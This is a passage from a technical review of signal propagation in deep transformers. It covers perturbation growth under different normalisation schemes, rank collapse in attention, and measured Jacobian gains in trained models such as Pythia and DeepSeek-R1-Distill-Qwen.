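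Averaging does not cancel a perturbation that is the same at every position. Alekseev's full equations track such shared perturbations separately. Once the tokens are nearly aligned, the squared gain of a shared perturbation is about 1 + (s + a)/q per block, so it grows about as fast as the stream, while differences between tokens grow more slowly. In a random perturbation of 196 tokens, only 1/196 of the squared length is shared, so the shared part usually makes little difference to the average. It did matter in a test with σ_OV = 1.2, where ζ is only 0.11 and the rest of the perturbation hardly grows.

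### Why tanh-like functions behave differently

Some recent transformers replace LayerNorm with a function applied to each entry h separately. Dynamic Tanh uses tanh(αh) and Derf uses the error function, erf(αh), where α is learned. Like LayerNorm, these functions bound a sub-layer's input, and the stream again grows linearly with depth. But perturbations grow much faster than with LayerNorm, as the table shows.

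LayerNorm divides every entry of a perturbation by √q, so the mean squared response falls as 1/q. A tanh-like function responds to a perturbation only where the entry of the stream is close to zero. When the entries have a typical size of √q, the share of them near zero is proportional to 1/√q, but in those entries the function passes on the perturbation at full strength. The mean squared response therefore falls only as 1/√q. Since q is proportional to depth, the squared gain of block k is 1 plus a constant over √k. These constants add up to a multiple of √b, and the total grows as

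exp(√(b/λ))

where λ depends on the weight variances and on the activation function. This stretched-exponential growth is the same law that Yang and Schoenholz found for tanh residual networks. Alekseev and Doshi and colleagues call it subcritical. By the definitions used here, it lies between marginal and chaotic, because it outgrows every power of depth while its rate per block still falls to zero. A smaller α slows the growth at any given depth, but it doesn't change the law.

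Alekseev tested both predictions on an untrained vision transformer with 128 blocks, vectors of 768 entries and 196 tokens per image. For each of 120 photographs, Alekseev estimated the mean squared gain from various blocks to the last one, averaged over eight draws of the weights. In the middle and deep blocks, theory and measurement typically differed by a factor of less than 1.25. The match was poorer in early blocks and worst with large attention weights. For the LayerNorm model, the theory also mispredicted the overall scale of growth from the input. The first few blocks determine that scale, so Alekseev started that comparison at block 8.

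Short training runs also agreed with the theory. The LayerNorm models learned at about the same pace at every depth tested, whereas the Derf models failed to converge beyond a certain depth, which was greater for smaller α. Alekseev ran each configuration only once, so the exact depth at which training failed is uncertain. Gradient growth didn't fully explain the differences in training speed, since Derf models with the same gradient growth as a LayerNorm model still tended to converge more slowly.

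### Post-LayerNorm

The original design normalises the stream after every sub-layer, which resets q to 1, so the weakening that protects a pre-LayerNorm network does not occur. Under the same assumptions as before, an MLP sub-layer multiplies the squared lengths of the perturbation and the stream by 1 + s, and the normalisation then divides both by 1 + s. Attention multiplies the stream's squared length by 1 + a but leaves a token-specific perturbation almost unchanged, so the normalisation that follows shrinks the perturbation's squared length by a factor of about 1 + a in every block.

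With the vision transformer's starting weights, a perturbation would shrink to 23 percent of its length in 32 blocks and to 0.3 percent in 128. In the pre-LayerNorm network, the perturbation shrinks relative to the residual stream for the same reason, but each block shrinks it by a smaller fraction than the last, so the decay follows a power law.

Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Get Stable*, derived how post-LayerNorm and pre-LayerNorm transformers differ without assuming that the tokens are independent. In a post-LayerNorm transformer, gradients grow or vanish exponentially with the number of layers. In a pre-LayerNorm transformer, the variances of the signal and the gradient both grow at most linearly with depth. Kedia and colleagues compared their formulas with untrained 192-layer models processing real text and found an average error of 6.8 percent, whereas Alekseev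 tested only images and synthetic inputs.

### Bounds that hold for any weights

These results are all averages over random weights. Gu, Tyrrell and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives*, instead study the worst case for any weights within fixed limits. They describe each type of layer by two exponents. The layer's update can grow at most as the stream's length raised to the growth exponent, and its Jacobian at most as that length raised to the sensitivity exponent. They use these exponents to calculate a certified depth, up to which neither the stream nor the gradients can exceed the largest number the computer can store.

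When the growth exponent is below 1, the bound on the stream's length grows as a power of depth. At 1, the bound grows exponentially, and above 1 it grows as an exponential of an exponential, which allows very few layers. Pre-LayerNorm can lower both the growth and sensitivity exponents to 0. Attention without normalisation has a sensitivity exponent of 2, because its scores multiply pairs of token vectors and the resulting weights multiply the vectors again. Normalising the inputs to those scores lowers this exponent to 1, and doing so stopped training from diverging in a GPT-2 model without other normalisation.

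The certificates do not rely on random weights, so they can hold throughout training, but they are loose. If each pre-LayerNorm layer's response is at most as long as the perturbation, the bound doubles at every layer and reaches the 32-bit limit after 128 layers, whereas Alekseev's theory predicts a power law for the same design. Gu and colleagues note that their threshold differs from the edge of chaos because it concerns the size of numbers, not whether two inputs become more or less alike.

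### Which assumptions survive training

The power law rests on four assumptions, and training undermines three of them.

In a layer of N entries, averages fluctuate by an amount of order 1/√N, and the effects add up with depth, so their size depends on the ratio of depth to width. In Llama 3.1 8B this ratio is less than 0.01. Tamai and colleagues found that in very narrow tanh networks the Lyapunov exponent was negative for all the weight variances they plotted, but with 50 entries per layer it was already close to the infinite-width value. According to *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026), finite width moves the edge of chaos to a somewhat larger weight variance. For a language model with thousands of entries per vector, finite width is probably the least serious of the theory's problems.

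Uniform attention describes a trained model poorly, because a trained model gives some tokens more attention weight than others. A perturbation can also shift weight between tokens, an effect that Alekseev leaves out because it is tiny in wide random networks. The effect can be larger in other settings. When Kedia and colleagues doubled the starting size of the weights that determine the attention scores, gradients grew 10,000-fold through a 192-layer model. The theory also assumes that every token attends to all the others, but in most language models tokens attend only to earlier ones, so a token near the start of a text has few to average over.

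The symmetric-token assumption requires all token vectors to have the same length and every pair to form the same angle. Real images violate this at the input, but the differences faded with depth in Alekseev's random networks. In trained language models, tokens can instead become less symmetric with depth. Li and colleagues saw a few token vectors jump in length in the older Qwen model.

Training most directly breaks the assumption of independent random weights, but part of the derivation still holds. Even if the size of the update varies across layers, the squared gain of a ReLU layer is still q(l+1)/q(l), and relative growth is still zero. The power law, however, requires updates of similar size in every layer, and the evidence that this holds after training is mixed. Kedia and colleagues found that the stream's variance still grew linearly in a 48-layer model after 100,000 training steps,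 and that the gradients of a 64-layer model with 30 billion weights still followed their formula after 150,000 steps. In Kim and colleagues' trained models, the stream's growth became roughly exponential.

Zero relative growth in turn depends on the responses being, on average, at right angles to the perturbation. Even small departures from a right angle change the gain a lot, because deep in the stack the squared response is small compared with the squared perturbation. In the example with s = 0.5, the squared gain after 32 layers is 17. If training gave every layer's response a cosine of 0.1 with the perturbation (an angle of 84 degrees), and the stream grew as before, the squared gain would be about 82. With a cosine of −0.1, it would be about 3.

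## How is rank collapse related to the shrinking of differences?

Random attention makes the token vectors of a text more and more alike in direction, and in rank collapse they all end up pointing the same way. This happens because attention averages the vectors, and the averages differ less from one another than the original vectors do.

### Averaging three tokens

Take three tokens at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Suppose each token gives all three the same attention weight, and the layer outputs the average as it is. Without a residual connection (also called a skip connection), all three tokens become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) after one layer, and no later layer can tell them apart. With a residual connection, each token keeps its own vector and adds the average:

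| Layers | Angle between two tokens | Length of the average token | Distance between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0.58 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 60° | 1.15 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 34° | 2.31 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 17° | 4.62 | 1.41 |

The part the tokens share doubles at every layer while the distance between them stays the same, so their vectors point in increasingly similar directions. Rank collapse therefore means that the differences between tokens become small relative to the part they share, whether the differences shrink, stay the same or grow.

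### Attention without residual connections

In a network made only of attention layers, the differences between tokens shrink faster than exponentially. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) subtract the single vector that best fits all the tokens from each of them and measure the size r of what remains. They prove that a layer turns r into at most c·r³, where c depends on the weights. If c is 1 and r starts at 0.5, r is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 7 × 10⁻⁹ after three. If each layer halved r instead, the same reduction would take 26 layers.

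The cube comes from the way attention computes its weights. The scores are products of pairs of token vectors, and a softmax turns them into weights. Adding the same amount to all of a token's scores doesn't change its weights, so two tokens' attention weights differ only by an amount of order r². Attention uses these weights to average vectors that themselves differ by about r, so the differences between the outputs are of order r³. Tokens that are already similar attend to the text in nearly the same way, which makes them even more similar. The proof guarantees collapse only when the model's weights are small enough, but Dong and colleagues saw it far more widely in experiments.

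Residual connections let information bypass the averaging by adding routes from input to output that skip most or all of the attention layers. The route that skips them all delivers the original vectors. Dong and colleagues show that, with residual connections, there are weights for which the differences never shrink, the simplest case being attention that outputs zero, but they don't prove this for typical weights. MLPs can also slow the collapse, and they slow it more if they stretch differences more strongly.

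The same study tested three pretrained models, BERT, Albert and XLNet, on Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens. All three collapsed within a few layers when the residual connections were removed, with both random and trained weights. MLPs did not seem to help, but the evidence for this is weak, because without residual connections a trained MLP receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

### Which perturbations averaging removes

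A token's attention weights add up to 1, so a change made equally to all tokens passes through the averaging at full size. The attention matrix therefore has an eigenvalue of 1 for the direction in which all tokens change together. Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, prove that for random attention over n unrelated tokens, all other eigenvalues shrink at least as fast as 1/√n. Because of this spectral gap, a single attention layer makes tokens more alike in a longer text than in a shorter one, an effect they call rank collapse in width. Subtracting 1/n from every attention weight closes the gap, but if attention is exactly uniform, it sets every weight to zero.

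The theorem assumes that every token can attend to every other. If tokens attend evenly, but only to themselves and earlier tokens, the eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the gap between the first two is 1/2 however long the text is.

The earlier example with three tokens shows what collapse implies for perturbations. The table gives the gain of one layer, with the changes to all three tokens combined into one long vector.

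| Perturbation | Attention alone | Attention alone, output tripled | Attention with residual connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same change to all three tokens | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| A change to one token | 0.58 | 1.73 | 1.41 |
| Opposite changes to two tokens | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the middle column, the tokens become identical after one layer, yet a perturbation shared by all tokens triples in length at every layer. A change to a single token also grows, because a third of its squared length is shared. With 1,000 tokens, only a thousandth would be shared, so the change would shrink to about a tenth of its original length in the first layer. It would then triple at each further layer and exceed its original length by the fourth layer.

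Perturbations can grow strongly even when the tokens collapse. All tokens may end up pointing in one direction, while a slight change to the prompt produces a very different direction. The absence of collapse doesn't imply that perturbations grow either, since a layer that adds nothing to the residual stream preserves both the tokens and every perturbation. Even where the differences between tokens shrink, they cover few of the possible directions. Sixteen tokens can differ from their average in at most 15 independent directions, while the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096.

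### Residual connections in very deep networks

Residual connections can prevent complete collapse in a network of fixed depth, but this protection weakens with depth. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022) calculates the average cosine between tokens in a transformer with uniform attention, random weights, no normalisation and a linear function in place of ReLU. The cosine tends to 1 as the number of layers grows. For 128 tokens that start at right angles, the paper's formulas give 0.97 after only 12 layers.

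As a remedy, they propose multiplying each sub-layer's contribution by a number proportional to 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. The squared contributions then add up to the same total at any depth. In the example with 12 layers, multiplying by exactly 1/√L leaves the average cosine at about 0.01. Kedia and colleagues use a related scaling scheme, DeepScaleLM, to train models with 1,000 layers.

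Pre-LayerNorm has a similar effect without explicit scaling. The stream grows with depth while attention's contribution stays about the same size, so each layer changes the tokens' directions less than the one before. The recurrences of the previous section imply that, once the tokens are nearly aligned, 1 minus their cosine falls as depth to the power −(1 − ζ). For the vision transformer with ζ ≈ 0.66, making the network ten times as deep would only about halve this difference. Noci and colleagues also found in simulations that pre-LayerNorm slows the alignment of tokens.

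Collapse hampers training because it removes the gradients of the query and key weights, which determine where each token attends. When all tokens are the same, every weighted average of them is the same, so changing the attention weights has no effect on the output. Noci and colleagues derive the size of the gradients when every pair among n tokens has cosine c. The gradient of the query weights is proportional to 1 − c. The gradient of the value weights, which transform the vectors before averaging, is proportional to the square root of 1 + c(n − 1). As c rises from 0 to 0.9 in a text of 100 tokens, the query gradient falls to a tenth of its size and the value gradient becomes 9.5 times as large.

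This imbalance may explain why transformers are usually trained with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. In a German-to-English translation test, Noci and colleagues removed all normalisation, scaled the residual branches and added a factor inside the softmax to strengthen the query and key gradients. Plain gradient descent then scored 35.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. With post-LayerNorm, Adam scored 35.4 and plain gradient descent only 31.4.

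### When attention stops averaging

Uniform attention is a good approximation only while the scores are small. Larger query and key weights spread the scores out, and some tokens then receive far more attention than others. If the tokens are unrelated, the scores behave like independent normal numbers, and the weight on token j is

e^(s·z_j) / Σ_k e^(s·z_k)

where each z is a standard normal variable and s is the standard deviation of the scores. The same expression appears in the random energy model, which physicists use to study disordered materials. There it gives the probability of finding a system in one of n states with random energies, and s corresponds to the inverse of temperature. When the temperature drops below a critical value, the system freezes into a handful of states with the lowest energies.

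For attention, the critical value is s = √(2 log n), or about 3.7 for 1,000 tokens and 4.8 for 100,000. Well below this value, attention averages over many tokens. With s = 1 and 1,000 tokens, for example, attention is about as concentrated as if 370 tokens shared it equally. This is the regime of rank collapse, where a network depends on its residual connections to keep tokens distinct.

Above the critical value, a few tokens take most of the weight, however long the text is. At twice the critical value, attention is about as concentrated as if only two tokens shared it. Different tokens attend mainly to different tokens, so their outputs stay distinct. The drawback is entropy collapse, in which the entropy of attention, a measure of how widely a token spreads its attention, falls far below its maximum of log n. When one token holds nearly all the weight, small changes in the scores usually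 have little effect, so the query and key weights again receive little gradient.

Rank collapse can also reinforce itself by making each token's attention scores for the others more similar. When the tokens have a cosine similarity of c with one another, the spread of these scores is multiplied by √(1 − c). At a cosine similarity of 0.9, a network with 1,000 tokens would need scores with s ≈ 12 instead of 3.7 to leave the averaging regime.

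### Two exponents, for angles and for gradients

MLPs can push tokens apart while attention pulls them together. Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers*, calculate which effect is stronger in a random transformer. They assume that all tokens have the same squared length q and that every pair has the same dot product p, so p and q describe the whole arrangement. Aligned tokens stay aligned, so p = q is always a fixed point. When the tokens are almost aligned, a block multiplies 1 − p/q by a factor whose logarithm is called the angle exponent, λ_a.

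If λ_a is negative, the tokens collapse exponentially. If it is positive, nearby tokens separate until all pairs form the same fixed angle. If it is zero, 1 − p/q still decays, but only as 1/depth. In an example with tanh MLPs, where attention and the MLP each contribute with a squared weight of 1/8, the tokens collapse when the MLP's weight scale is below about 2 and stay apart when it is above.

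The gradient exponent λ_g is the growth rate per block of the squared size of the cumulative Jacobian, and so of the mean squared gain. In a plain fully connected network, the same threshold separates converging from diverging inputs and vanishing from exploding gradients. In a transformer, the two thresholds differ, and the formulas of Cowsik and colleagues show why. In the example, attention reduces the squared length of a difference between tokens to 7/8 of its previous value. A perturbation common to all tokens also loses an eighth on the residual path, but it regains about as much through the attention average. The MLP then multiplies both squared lengths by the same factor. The squared length of a common perturbation therefore grows by about 14 percent per block relative to that of a difference between tokens, so common perturbations determine λ_g in a deep enough network.

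Between the two thresholds, the tokens collapse onto one direction while gradients explode. The middle column of the perturbation table describes the same situation, but here the network has residual connections, normalisation and MLPs. In simulations, the gradient threshold did lie at smaller MLP weights than the angle threshold, whether or not attention was restricted to earlier tokens.

Cowsik and colleagues then trained 16-layer transformers on photographs of 101 kinds of food, with many combinations of MLP weight scale and branch strength. Low test loss required both exponents to be close to zero at the start of training. A formula that uses only the larger of their two weighted deviations from zero predicted the final test loss well, for losses up to the level of random guessing.

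The evidence comes from networks of one depth, trained on one image dataset for 15 passes through the data, so it doesn't show that the same two numbers would predict the loss of a large language model. These networks also shrink the residual path slightly at every sub-layer to keep the stream's length stable. With an ordinary residual connection, both exponents approach zero with depth, which gives the power laws described in the previous section.

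### Clusters and real text

Some theories replace the random weights with fixed attention weights that are the same at every layer. Farid reviews a series of such models by Geshkovski and colleagues, in which tokens move on a sphere and each drifts towards a weighted average of the others. For broad choices of weights, the tokens gather into clusters, and in the simplest cases into a single point. When attention strongly favours similar tokens, several clusters form and can persist for an exponentially long time before merging. A model with a few dozen layers may therefore end long before all its tokens would merge into one point. On a circle, the equations closely resemble the Kuramoto model of synchronising oscillators.

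Farid also measured token agreement in the 12-block version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Agreement is the length of the average token vector after each vector is scaled to length 1, so it equals 1 if all the vectors point the same way. With random weights, agreement, averaged over 20 prompts, rose from 0.19 to 0.80 through the network, as the theory of collapse predicts. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87.

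The trained model's tokens share a large common component but do not become steadily more alike. An agreement of 0.8 corresponds to an average cosine of only about 0.6, and up to 36 percent of the squared length can still lie outside the shared direction. Measuring only the last layer would have missed the contrast between the random and trained networks, because they end with similar agreement. The measurement does not show how GPT-2 responds to perturbations, for the reasons given in the three-token example.

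### Inducing collapse and trying to reverse it

Weakening a trained model's residual connections can force collapse. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, did this to pre-LayerNorm language models with 12 or 24 blocks and about 10 million weights. They multiplied the residual path in every sub-layer by a number α, which they kept at 1 for the first 1,500 training steps and then lowered to 0.02. To measure collapse, they subtracted the average token and counted how many directions the remaining differences effectively spanned.

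The models collapsed only when α fell to 0.02 to 0.03. In a random network with ReLU, uniform attention and equal contributions from attention and the MLP, each block would multiply 1 minus the cosine similarity between nearly aligned tokens by α². At α = 0.1, that is a hundredfold reduction per block, but the trained networks had not collapsed at that value. They had evidently learned to keep tokens apart by other means, and their attention was much less uniform than assumed in the theory.

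After the collapse, attention was almost uniform, and the models predicted text barely better than a model that uses only token frequencies. Neither further training nor extra loss terms that rewarded more varied tokens helped, even though one of these terms produced a gradient about 9 percent as large as the main task's. In 17 of 18 collapsed networks, the main task's gradient on the query and key weights was below 10⁻⁶ in every block, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks. Noci and colleagues had derived this loss of gradient for random weights. The extra term's gradient was large near the input but faded towards the output, where the collapse was completed.

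Setting α back to 1, without changing any weights, immediately raised the query and key gradients by a factor of about 10 million or more. When Hofmann and Mäder instead raised α gradually back to 1, all 18 networks recovered varied tokens, but only at values of α at least 12 times as high as those at which they had collapsed. At a fixed α of 0.1, where no network had collapsed while α was being lowered, only 7 of 18 recovered. Waiting longer before raising α to 0.3 delayed recovery in the 12-block models and prevented it in the 24-block ones.

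After the tokens recovered, the models' loss remained 0.21 to 0.56 nats (the natural-log unit of loss) above that of healthy models, though lost training time may account for part of this gap.

A sudden increase in the learning rate produced a different kind of collapse. With the residual connections intact, 200 updates at 16 times the normal rate made the tokens lose their variety, but the query and key gradients stayed far larger than in the other collapsed networks. All eight models recovered without intervention. At 32 times the normal rate, none recovered within the 4,000 steps allowed, although their tokens were slowly becoming more varied. Heavier weight decay and larger initial weights caused no collapse as long as the residual connections stayed at full strength.

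## How fast do small changes grow in trained language models?

The theory of random weights predicts slow growth, but training changes the weights, so the growth of perturbations in a trained model has to be measured. Pythia, a family of open language models from the non-profit EleutherAI, suits this purpose because its developers published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from many stages of training. Farid measured top gains in eleven checkpoints of Pythia-70M, which has 6 layers and 70 million weights, and in six checkpoints of Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers.

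### Pythia before and after training

All figures in the table are averages over eight 16-token prompts. The last two rows are approximate because they are calculated from the exponents and the alignment ratio.

| | 70M, before | 70M, after | 160M, before | 160M, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean relative exponent per layer | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole stack | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
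| Alignment ratio | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Top gain of the whole stack | 185 | 800 to 1,200 | 220 | 1,050 |
| Product of the layers' top gains | 2,400 | 200 million | 30,000 | 50 trillion |

Training made every layer stretch perturbations more. The perturbation that a layer stretches most grew about 2 times as much as the residual stream before training, and about 9 or 10 times as much by the end. If the perturbation leaving each layer of the trained Pythia-160M pointed exactly in the direction that the next layer stretches most, the 12 layers together would lengthen it by a factor of about 50 trillion. The largest actual gain across the 12 layers is e^(12 × 0.58), or about 1,050.

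The whole-stack exponent of Pythia-70M settled by step 4,000 of 143,000, while the exponents of its single layers were still rising at the last checkpoint. The last layer's relative exponent fell before it rose, from 0.53 before training to 0.22 at step 128. Before training, the exponents in both models decreased with depth, from about 1.2 in the first layer to 0.53 and 0.39 in the last. This fits the theory, in which later layers respond more weakly because the residual stream vector is longer.

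Both trained stacks have a top gain of about 1,000, although one has twice as many layers as the other. Storm and colleagues saw the gain level off in a similar way in small classifiers, but these two models are too few to establish a rule.

Much of this gain only matches the growth of the stream itself. Farid does not report how much the stream grew, but it can be calculated from the published figures. Dividing the stack's log gain by the alignment ratio gives the sum of the layers' log gains, and subtracting the relative exponents from that sum gives the log growth of the stream. By this calculation, the stream became about 27 times as long in both models before training, and roughly 80 to 800 times as long after it. Relative to the stream, the stack's top gain was about 7 or 8 before training and between 1.5 and 10 afterwards, so there is no sign that training made the whole stack more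 sensitive in relative terms. However, one or two very long token vectors could account for most of the stream's growth, and a perturbation to an ordinary token might still grow a good deal relative to that token's own vector.

The 1,000-fold growth also applies to only one direction out of 12,288, since Pythia-160M keeps 768 numbers for each of the 16 tokens. The root-mean-square gain over all directions is at least 1,050/√12,288, or about 9.5, but the top gain alone doesn't determine its exact value.

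The sample is small. The prompts are short, neutral sentence openings, and Farid repeated those with fewer than 16 tokens to reach that length. Longer texts can only raise the top gain. Pythia-160M is also about 50 times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, so the same measurements might be quite different in a larger model.

### A rise, a plateau and a fall

A particular perturbation may grow far less than the worst case, so Jaca and colleagues tracked perturbations through the 28 layers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They shifted a single token's vector slightly in several directions and measured the length of the difference after each layer. The difference grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about the same through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, its length was proportional to the size of the original shift, as a linear approximation predicts.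 They found the same pattern in Phi-4-mini-instruct, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights.

Jaca and colleagues suggest that the model spreads information from the context widely in the middle layers and settles on a next token in the last ones. The profile is consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it. They also calculated the Jacobian of each part of a block separately, which helps explain where growth can come from.

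### What each part of a block does to a perturbation

The MLP in these models is gated. It multiplies the input by two different matrices, passes one of the results through a smooth relative of ReLU called SiLU, and multiplies the two results entry by entry:

MLP(x) = W_down ( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x )

Each hidden neuron thus computes a product, SiLU(g) · u, where g and u are its two inputs. A perturbation changes both, so by the product rule the neuron's output changes by

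SiLU(g) · δu + u · SiLU′(g) · δg

The Jacobian of the whole MLP combines these changes across all neurons and multiplies them by W_down. If g = 2 and u = 3, the neuron multiplies δu by 1.76 and δg by 3.27. If g = 4 and u = 6, the factors are 3.93 and 6.32. Doubling both inputs therefore roughly doubles both factors. An active ReLU neuron without a gate would have the same factor in both cases.

In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the MLP's top gain was above 1 in every layer, and its mean squared gain was above 1 in all but the first few. Both gains and the activity of the neurons rose towards the end of the network. Jaca and colleagues predicted the mean squared gain well from just the overall size of the weight matrices and the average activity. The main exceptions were the second and third layers, where a few outlier tokens raised the measured average.

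Attention responds to a perturbation in two ways. Let A be the matrix of attention weights, X the token vectors that attention receives, and W the matrix that transforms them. Attention outputs AXW, so a change δX produces

δY = (δA) X W + A (δX) W

The first term is changed routing, in which the perturbation alters where tokens attend. The second is fixed mixing, in which attention averages the perturbation with the same weights as in the unchanged run. The size of the first term depends on how evenly a token divides its attention. Suppose a token attends equally to two others whose transformed vectors are a distance of 10 apart. If a perturbation raises the difference between their scores by 0.1, about 2.5 percent of the attention moves from one to the other, and the output shifts by 0.25. If the token already gave 99 percent of its attention to one of them, the same perturbation would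 shift the output by only about 0.01. Changed routing therefore disappears when attention settles on a single token. In the model that Jaca and colleagues studied, the entropy of attention was between 40 and 80 percent of its maximum, so perturbations could still change the routing.

They conclude that all the stretching by the attention weights comes from changed routing, because averaging cannot lengthen anything. Averaging cannot lengthen a perturbation in any single output vector, but it can increase the total length across all positions. If 100 tokens all attend fully to the first one, mixing with fixed weights copies a perturbation of the first token to 100 places, and its total length increases tenfold. Jaca and colleagues found that attention's top gain over a whole text was above 1 in every layer and grew roughly as the square root of the number of tokens. Copying alone would produce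 that square-root growth, so the finding does not show that routing is responsible.

Neither set of gains includes the normalisation that comes first. With S for the root-mean-square size of the stream vector's entries, the Jacobian of RMSNorm is

(1/S) (I − x xᵀ/|x|²)

The bracket removes the part of the perturbation along x, and the division by S means that a longer stream vector weakens the response. Models also multiply each entry by a learned weight, which this formula leaves out.

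Gu and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight GPT-2 model without LayerNorm, and so without this division. After 6,750 steps, the largest attention score in block 10 was about 40,000, and they estimated that attention there could amplify a perturbation 390,000-fold. The values in the stream were still far below the largest number the computer could store, and training was unstable because of the size of the derivatives, not the vectors.

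Finally, the identity path adds back the original perturbation. If r is the response of attention or the MLP to a perturbation δ, the new squared length is

|δ|² + |r|² + 2 δ·r

Jaca and colleagues describe normalisation as the part of the block that counteracts stretching. Normalisation weakens the block's response to the perturbation, but even with no response, the perturbation would keep its length. Its length can fall only if the last term is negative, which means the response partly cancels the perturbation. The shrinkage in the last layers therefore comes from the learned weights and cannot be explained by a long stream alone.

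The same equation also explains the plateau. Attention and the MLP still have top gains above 1 there, but the particular perturbation may lie mostly in directions they hardly stretch, and the large norm of the residual stream has already weakened their response.

### How a growing stream weakens later blocks

The table is for a sub-layer that responds to a change in its normalised input with a vector twice as long as the change, assuming that this vector is at right angles to the perturbation.

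| Size S of the stream's entries | Response as a share of the perturbation | Gain of one sub-layer | Gain of ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.24 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.02 | 1.22 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 1.001 | 1.01 |

The sub-layer is the same in all three rows, so a perturbation can grow very quickly at the start of the network, where the stream is still short, and barely at all later. This probably explains much of the early rise and the plateau that Jaca and colleagues observed.

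*Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) uses the term "branch-to-skip ratio" for the size of the response relative to the identity path. In the random ReLU stack of section 3 with s = 0.5, this ratio falls from 0.71 in layer 1 to 0.17 in layer 32.

Everett also expands the product of the layers' Jacobians into a sum of paths, each taking either the identity or the response at each layer. In the same ReLU example, the final squared length of a perturbation comes from paths that pass through only 2.6 of the 32 responses on average. A perturbation rarely goes through a long chain of layers that each transform the last one's response, so the network behaves somewhat like a collection of shallow ones.

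This reasoning is less certain for trained models. Kim and colleagues found that their streams often grow roughly exponentially, and *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) confirms this. Such growth would make later blocks fade even faster if their response to perturbations stayed the same size. But normalisation gives every sub-layer an input of about the same size, so the stream can grow exponentially only if later sub-layers write longer and longer updates. Larger weights would lengthen the updates but also strengthen the response to perturbations, and the two effects could cancel, leaving the ratio unchanged with depth. If instead the longer updates are nearly the same for every input, the response grows more slowly than the stream and the later blocks do fade.

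### Do deep blocks turn into the identity?

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that pre-LayerNorm makes deep layers contribute less, a problem they call the curse of depth. They removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models and tested each resulting model on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Removing an early layer seriously hurt performance, but many of the layers beyond the eighteenth could be removed individually with little effect. In BERT-Large, which uses post-LayerNorm, the late layers mattered more than the early ones.

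They prove that if the stream's variance grows exponentially with depth, the gain of the whole stack stays below a fixed limit however many layers it has, so very deep layers must be close to the identity. But the proof also assumes that sub-layers are equally strong at every depth. Such sub-layers write updates of limited length, so the stream's length can grow at most in proportion to depth, and its variance at most as the square of depth. Exponential growth is therefore impossible under the proof's own assumptions. Real deep blocks may still approach the identity, but the proof does not establish that they do.

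As direct evidence, Sun and colleagues plot Jacobians from LLaMA2-7B as heat maps. The diagonal stands out more and more in later layers, while the other entries fade. Such a heat map can make a block look closer to the identity than it is, for two reasons. First, the stream has 4,096 entries, so the Jacobian has about 16.8 million. If the block's response were as long as the perturbation itself and spread evenly, it would add only about 1/64 to each entry, compared with the ones that the identity puts on the diagonal. Second, the heat maps show averages over tokens. The identity is the same for every token, so it survives the averaging, while responses that differ from token to token partly cancel.

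In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) use a better measure, the combined size of all the entries of J − I, which properly counts many small responses. In the models they trained, which had 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers, this distance from the identity fell with depth.

Muhtar and colleagues also replaced each layer with the linear function that best approximated it, and counted the layer as effective if the loss rose by more than 10 percent. All 12 layers of the shallowest model passed this test, but only 18 of the 32 layers in the deepest model did. The deepest model still predicted text slightly better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 13.47 against 13.72. Layers that fail the test are nearly linear, but they can still be far from the identity and stretch perturbations strongly.

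The rising MLP gains in the study by Jaca and colleagues are consistent with the falling distance from the identity. The gains measure how the MLP responds to its normalised input, before accounting for the length of the residual stream vector, whereas J − I includes the division by that length. If the MLP's response doubles between two layers while the vector becomes four times as long, the gain doubles and the distance from the identity halves.

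Proposed remedies have had mixed results. Sun and colleagues multiply the output of each LayerNorm by 1/√l, where l is the layer number. This slows the growth of the residual stream, and it lowered training loss in models with 130 million to 7 billion weights. They attribute the improvement to more useful deep layers. At the start of training, though, the scaling weakens a deep layer's response because it directly shrinks that layer's input. In the random ReLU example, the branch-to-skip ratio of the thirty-second layer falls from 0.17 to 0.07. Any strengthening of deep layers must therefore happen during training.

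*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) casts doubt on whether that happens. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, the same scaling shifted the measured use of depth towards earlier layers, and the models' predictions settled sooner. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes widening the stream instead of damping it, tested much deeper models. With the scaling, the loss got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-LayerNorm models kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse at 512. Individual deep layers in a pre-LayerNorm model may do little, but together they evidently still help at depths well beyond those of most current models.

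Muhtar and colleagues suggest other ways to slow the stream's growth. They found lower stream variance and more effective layers with stronger weight decay, longer training texts, attention heads that share keys and values, and MLPs that use only some of their parts for each token. They describe this as an association, and several of these choices also have other effects on training.

### Designs that limit the gain

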